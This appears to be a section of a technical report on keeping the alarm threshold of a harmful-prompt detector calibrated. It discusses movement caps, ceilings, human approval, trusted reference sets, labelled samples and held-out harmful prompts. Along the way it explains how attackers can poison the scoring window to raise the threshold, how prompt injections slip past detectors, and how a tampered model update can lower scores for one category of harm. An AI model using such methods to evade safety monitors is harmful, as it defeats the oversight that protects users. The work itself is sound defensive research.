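### Limits on movement

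The remaining defences leave the window unchanged and restrict how the operator updates T from it. A movement cap sets a fixed limit on how much T can change at each reset. For example, an operator might reset T daily from the last 100,000 prompts and let it change by at most 0.1 each time.

Consider two events in the worked case. In the first, an attacker starts supplying 2% of traffic with prompts that score 5. Without the cap, T would jump to 5 at the next reset and the detection rate would fall to 2.3%. In the second, a model update adds one point to every score, and T should rise to 3.33. With the cap, T follows the same path in both cases for the first ten days:

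| Resets | T | Detection rate under attack | False-positive rate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 75% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 72% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 65% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 2.83 | 57% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 37% | 1.0% |

If 0.4% of prompts are harmful, the attack causes the capped detector to miss about 800 more of them than usual over the ten days after the first reset, while the uncapped detector would miss about 2,900 more. After the update, the capped detector produces about 34,000 false alarms beyond its target, compared with about 8,200 if the first reset could correct T in full. In this example, the cap prevents about 2,100 missed harmful prompts during the attack but adds about 26,000 false alarms after the update.

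An operator knows when a model update happens and can suspend the cap for one reset, after checking that the new threshold makes sense. Attackers may also know, since companies announce new models, and that reset would be the best one to target. The cap is more of a burden when users' behavior changes quickly and without warning.

A patient attacker can still move T as far with the cap as without it. Without the cap, raising T to 3.09 takes about 900 prompts in one window. With it, the attacker needs eight days and about 5,300 prompts, starting with about 240 on the first day. A cap on each change therefore leaves time to investigate, but it helps little if nobody does. It helps more against bursts. Under the rule that adjusts T after every request, with a step size of 0.01, a daily limit of 0.1 would stop a burst from moving T any further after about ten flags.

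#### Longer windows

A longer window also slows changes in T. If the window covers 30 days of traffic (3,000,000 prompts), injecting 1,000 prompts in one day raises T by only about 0.01. An attacker who supplies 2% of traffic needs 15 days before their prompts make up 1% of the window.

Injected prompts leave the window just as slowly. If an attacker supplies 3% of traffic for ten days and then stops, the injected prompts still make up 1% of the window for another 20 days. The threshold also adjusts slowly to legitimate changes. Three days after the one-point update, the false-positive rate is still 5.6%, and after 15 days it is 1.9%. Discarding the old scores at the update would fix this, but then the first day's traffic alone would determine T, and 1,000 prompts would again be enough to break the rule.

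#### A ceiling

A fixed ceiling limits the total rise in T instead of its speed. However many prompts an attacker sends and however long they continue, the detection rate can't fall below its value at the ceiling, provided the scores themselves don't change. A tight ceiling gives a better guarantee but blocks more of the corrections that honest drift requires:

| Ceiling | Lowest detection rate under attack | False-positive rate if all scores rise by 0.5 | False-positive rate if all scores rise by 1 |
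|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 73% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| 2.6 | 66% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Chance would rarely raise T to even the lowest of these ceilings, because T has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 when the window holds 100,000 scores. If T stays at the ceiling for several resets, traffic has changed or somebody is manipulating it, and a person should investigate in either case. The choice of ceiling therefore depends mainly on how many extra false alarms the service can tolerate until that person responds.

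When an update shifts the detector's scores, the same ceiling on the threshold allows a different minimum detection rate. If an update lowers every score by one point, a ceiling of 2.6 would allow the detection rate to fall to 27%. The operator needs to choose a new ceiling after every update, preferably using labeled harmful prompts.

### Automatic tightening, manual loosening

Because most attackers want to raise the threshold T, an operator can let T fall automatically but require a person to approve any rise. The attacker must then persuade that person or wear them down. If a model update lowers every score by one point, the detection rate drops to 37% until the next reset automatically restores it to 75%. If an update raises every score by one point, the false-positive rate stays at 9.2% until someone approves a higher T.

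However, a threshold that can only fall never recovers from an estimate that is too low. With windows of 1,000 prompts, the lowest of 30 successive estimates would typically be about 2.1, where the false-positive rate is nearly 2%. With windows of 100,000 prompts, these errors lower T by only about 0.02. Regular cycles in the scores have a larger effect. If everyone's scores are 0.3 lower at weekends, the first weekend sets T at 2.03, and 2.1% of benign prompts score above it on the following weekdays.

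An attacker who wants more false alarms can also exploit this. Filling half of one window with low-scoring prompts lowers T to 2.05, as it would under an ordinary quantile rule, but here T stays at 2.05 after those prompts stop. Setting a minimum value for T limits the damage.

Frequent approval requests create another weakness, because people who approve a small rise every Monday may stop examining the requests. The operator can send fewer requests by letting T move freely up to 0.1 above the last approved value. This limit must stay tied to the last approved value, because a limit measured from the previous day's T would let T rise by 0.1 every day without approval. Under this rule, an attacker can raise T without approval only to 2.43, where the detection rate is 72%. Any further rise needs approval from a person, who can first read a sample of the prompts it would affect.

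## Trusted prompts and labelled samples

Whoever approves a rise in the threshold T needs to know what caused it, and the scores alone can't show that. In the worked case, benign scores are around 0, harmful scores are around 3, and T starts at 2.33. Suppose 1% of the window is now harmless prompts that score about as high as harmful ones. They may come from honest users, such as students on a new computer security course, or from an attacker who sent the same prompts to raise T. Either way, the window holds the same scores in the same order.

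A rule based only on scores sets the same T whether the prompts come from the students or an attacker, but the right values differ. The students are benign users, so T must rise to 2.67 for the detector to flag 1% of benign prompts. If the prompts come from an attacker, T should stay at 2.33.

| T | False-positive rate if the students are real | False-positive rate for honest users under attack | Detection rate |
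|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 2.67 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 63% |

More elaborate statistics don't help, because a median, a fitted mixture or a long history of windows is also the same in both situations. A rule that barely reacts to the new prompts resists the attacker but flags about three quarters of what the students write. Shire and Kim cite a related proof that, for probes that predict a model's errors, no adjustment computed from unlabeled scores alone stays calibrated after every possible model update.

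Account records can separate the two situations if the attacker was careless, because 1,000 prompts from ten new accounts are easy to tell apart from 1,000 prompts from a university's students. They help less against an attacker with 1,000 accounts. The operator can rule out an attack for prompts it wrote itself or collected where outsiders couldn't add any. Labels can't separate the two situations, because the prompts are harmless in both, but they can distinguish both from a real rise in misuse, which could produce the same scores.

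### Recalibrating on a trusted reference set

Before each reset, the operator can re-score a trusted reference set of benign prompts and set T at the (1 − α) quantile of the new scores. Because this calculation uses no live traffic, injected prompts have no effect on T.

A reference set also makes the flag rate more informative. The rate stays near 2% for as long as an attacker supplies 1% of traffic above T, whereas under a window quantile it returns to 1% once the attack has succeeded.

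Stored prompts can also show whether T needs resetting. Shire and Kim counted how many stored benign prompts reached the old T before and after each model update, at many layers of the models, and flagged counts that had at least doubled or halved. This method caught 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate on other prompts had changed that much, and gave false alerts in 11% of the remaining cases.

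#### How many prompts the set needs

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a standard rule for setting T, which they use to detect manipulated images. With n benign scores sorted from lowest to highest, T is the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For 1,000 scores and a 1% target, T is the 991st-lowest score, or the tenth-highest. With fewer than 99 scores, the position is past the end of the list, so T is infinite and the detector flags nothing.

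This rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below its target on average if the stored prompts and future benign prompts come from the same distribution. Any one set of 1,000 stored prompts still has about a 46% chance of producing a T that flags more than 1% of future benign prompts. As calculated earlier, we need at least 299 independent benign prompts to be 95% confident that the rate is within a 1% limit, and at least 59 for a 5% limit.

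At those minimum sizes, T has to be the highest score in the set, which lowers detection. A larger set of m prompts allows a lower T. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses a rule equivalent to setting T at the r-th highest score, where r is the largest number for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}\le 0.05$$

The sum is the chance that fewer than r of the m prompts score in the top share α of the benign distribution. For a 1% limit in the worked case, the rule typically gives:

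| Benign prompts in the set | Position of T | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.23% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest | 0.47% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest | 0.84% | 73% |

The 95% confidence applies to a single reset. An operator who drew a new set of 299 prompts every month would have a nearly even chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a year.

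#### Too few examples, and a rate that didn't transfer

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applied the rule to probes that monitor AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, an agent used customer-management software through a web browser, and the probe predicted before each action whether the task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.874. Repeated runs of one task resemble one another, so the paper counted each task template once, which left 23 independent examples in which the task did not fail. The rule requires 29 such examples for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit, so it set T at infinity and the probe flagged nothing. The paper treats the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a refusal to set a threshold, not as a success.

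In the other test, the probe predicted whether the agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool output it had just read. The 100 independent safe cases used for calibration were enough to certify a T for a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. On 75 new safe cases, that T gave a rate of 18.7%, and two other monitors calibrated in the same way had rates of 20.0%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of a rate as high as 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different tasks, and the certificate couldn't cover that difference. The test used one 7-billion-parameter agent and one kind of attack, so it shows that such a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often.

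Each case in this test combined ten attempts at a task and counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any safe attempt. False alarms accumulate in the same way for an operator who reviews whole conversations. If the detector flags each benign prompt independently with a probability of 1%, it flags at least one prompt in 18% of benign 20-prompt conversations. If reviewers receive whole conversations, the reference set should therefore also consist of conversations.

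#### Representativeness

A reference set can show a correct false-positive rate while some users get far more false alarms than others. Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and found that the false-positive rate on their usual benign prompts rose by a factor of 1.17. On XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts likely to trigger needless refusals, the share flagged rose by a factor of 2.18. A check on the usual prompts alone would have missed this larger increase. An operator can record the kind of user or task behind each stored prompt and compute the rate for every group, but each group then needs enough prompts.

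Recalibration can work well when the new reference data match the new conditions. Yun and colleagues tested their detector under five severe changes to the benign images. After they recalibrated it on benign images with the same changes, its false-positive rate was between 4.50% and 5.36%, against a target of 5%. The operator of a chat service may not know what has changed or have clean examples of it, as these researchers did.

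#### Ageing

Re-scoring the stored prompts corrects for a new model but not for new behavior by users. In the student example, a reference set collected before the course began keeps T at 2.33, as if the students' prompts were an attack. If the scores of live benign prompts instead drift upward by 0.1 a month while the stored ones stay the same, the false-positive rate reaches 3.4% after five months.

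The operator therefore has to replace old prompts from time to time. Shire and Kim point out that re-scoring requires the prompts themselves, not only their old scores. A service that deletes users' prompts after a fixed period would need to write replacements, buy them or ask users for permission to keep some of their prompts.

#### Write access

Anyone who can write to the set can do damage with very few prompts, since ten in 1,000 were enough to disable the detector in Shire and Kim's tests. Access controls can protect the stored file, but an attacker's prompts can still enter the set when the operator refreshes it from live traffic. Suppose the operator replaces the oldest tenth of the set each month with randomly chosen live prompts that reviewers have judged harmless. If an attacker supplies 2% of traffic with harmless, high-scoring prompts, these will make up 0.2% of the set after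 one month and 1% after five, enough to break a 1% rule. Refreshing the set only with prompts that passed the detector would instead bring back the downward drift of T described earlier.

### Labeling a random sample of traffic

An operator who wants T to follow current users can have staff label a random sample of live prompts. The operator discards the harmful ones and sets T at the 99th percentile of the remaining prompts' scores. In the worked case, accurate labels keep T at about 2.33 even when 5% of traffic is harmful.

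Reading a fully random sample wastes most of the effort. Of 1,000 prompts, about 950 are benign, and only nine or ten of those score above the correct T, so the estimated false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.32 percentage points. Only the number of the other 940 benign prompts matters, and the system can count low-scoring prompts without anyone reading them.

The operator can instead label a random sample of the prompts that score above some lower level, such as 2. In a window of 100,000 prompts, about 6,400 score that high, and roughly 2,200 of those are benign. Labeling a sample of 55 from the 6,400 locates T about as precisely as labeling 1,000 prompts from the whole window. At a minute per prompt, that takes under an hour instead of about 17 hours.

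About 800 harmful prompts score below 2, and this method counts them as benign. That raises the estimated number of benign prompts only slightly, from 95,000 to 95,800. But the lower level must be well below the current T, because staff who label only flagged prompts can't tell how far T should fall after an update that lowers everyone's scores.

#### Harmless prompts that the attacker sends

Human reviewers, like an automatic judge, will correctly label an attacker's harmless prompts as benign, and T will still rise. Reviewers can't tell why somebody sent a prompt, and an attacker may copy a student's question word for word. Labels therefore need to be combined with a limit on each account.

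The table shows T in the worked case when an attacker fills 0.9% of a 100,000-prompt window with high-scoring prompts. It assumes that every honest account sent one prompt and that the operator labels accurately enough to ignore sampling error.

| Safeguard | 900 harmful prompts from 900 accounts | 900 harmless prompts from 10 accounts | 900 harmless prompts from 900 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
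| Labels | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| One prompt per account | 3.09 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Both | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

The two safeguards together still fail against harmless prompts from 900 separate accounts. Reviewers might notice near-identical wording or accounts created on the same day, but a careful attacker can avoid both. The operator then has to rely on a ceiling for T or a direct check of detection.

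### Checking detection before a reset takes effect

A detector can have the correct false-positive rate and still miss almost every attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for a language model in text such as an email or a web page. The tests included 150 injections that hijack the model's output, for example by telling it to answer in code or emoji, placed at the end of emails and tables. Biswas first set each detector's T for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, then set a second T for the same rate on the harmless emails and tables without injections.

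| Detector | False-positive rate on documents, T from ordinary prompts | Detection rate, T from ordinary prompts | Detection rate, T from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 14.5% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0% |

Recalibrating on exactly the right benign documents corrected the false-positive rate but removed most of the little detection there was. With AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63, the detectors could hardly tell hijacked documents from harmless ones, so no threshold T would have worked well. The injections all came from one collection and always appeared at the end of the document, which may affect the exact figures.

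The attacks that these detectors missed typically scored close to zero, so an operator who labeled only high-scoring prompts would never have read them. Random sampling would also be slow to find them, because in the worked case where 0.4% of traffic is harmful, only about one in 1,500 prompts scoring below 2 is harmful.

Biswas also tested a general chat model that judged whether a text contained an injection. At the threshold T set on ordinary prompts, it missed 80.5% of the hijacks, but its false-positive rate on documents was only 0.1% and its AUROC was 0.91. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. Lowering T would probably have helped, though an AUROC of 0.91 doesn't determine how many hijacks the model would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

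#### Re-scoring held-out harmful prompts

To catch such failures, an operator can keep a separate set of labeled harmful prompts. Before each reset, the system scores them with the current model and counts how many score above the proposed T. If the detection rate is below a fixed minimum, or too far below its last approved value, the system keeps the old T until someone investigates.

In the worked case, about 150 of 200 such prompts score above 2.33, and about 93 score above 3.09. If a rule allows detection to fall by at most five percentage points, the highest acceptable T is about 2.48. If a model update then lowers every score by one point, this limit automatically falls by one point too, whereas an operator with a fixed ceiling would have to choose a new one.

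In the example with the students, the check rejects a T of 2.67 whether or not the students are real, because detection would fall by 12 points either way. The check therefore doesn't identify the attacker. If the students are real, the operator has to accept more false alarms, accept less detection or improve the detector.

Sometimes no T meets both requirements. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set a minimum detection rate of 80% in advance for each of its four tests, and no monitor reached it at both the 5% and 10% false-positive targets. In the test with planted instructions, the T for the 5% target flagged none of the 75 safe cases and caught two of the 38 unsafe ones.

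The operator should also run the check separately for each kind of misuse, because an average can hide a large drop in one of them. A small rise in T made the detector miss most of the suffix attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues studied, but the average detection rate over all twelve families would have fallen by only 7.4 points if detection of the other eleven had stayed the same.

Shire and Kim tested a per-category check against an attacker who controls the model update and trains the new model to give one kind of harmful prompt lower scores. They kept between 47 and 99 harmful prompts for each of three categories and raised an alert if detection fell too far in any category. Eight of the models trained for the stronger version of the attack had lost at least ten points of detection in the targeted category, even after a reset on stored benign prompts. The check flagged all eight, including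 at least five that had evaded the researchers' other checks. However, they designed the check after seeing the attack's results, and no simulated attacker tried to avoid it.

They also note that such a check protects only the categories it covers, and only while the prompts stay secret. Secrecy matters for attacks on T as well. If an attacker learns that nearly all the held-out prompts score above 3.5, they can raise T to 3.4 without failing the check, then send harmful prompts that score below 3.4. The operator therefore needs to include harmful prompts that score only slightly above T, and add new ones as misuse changes.
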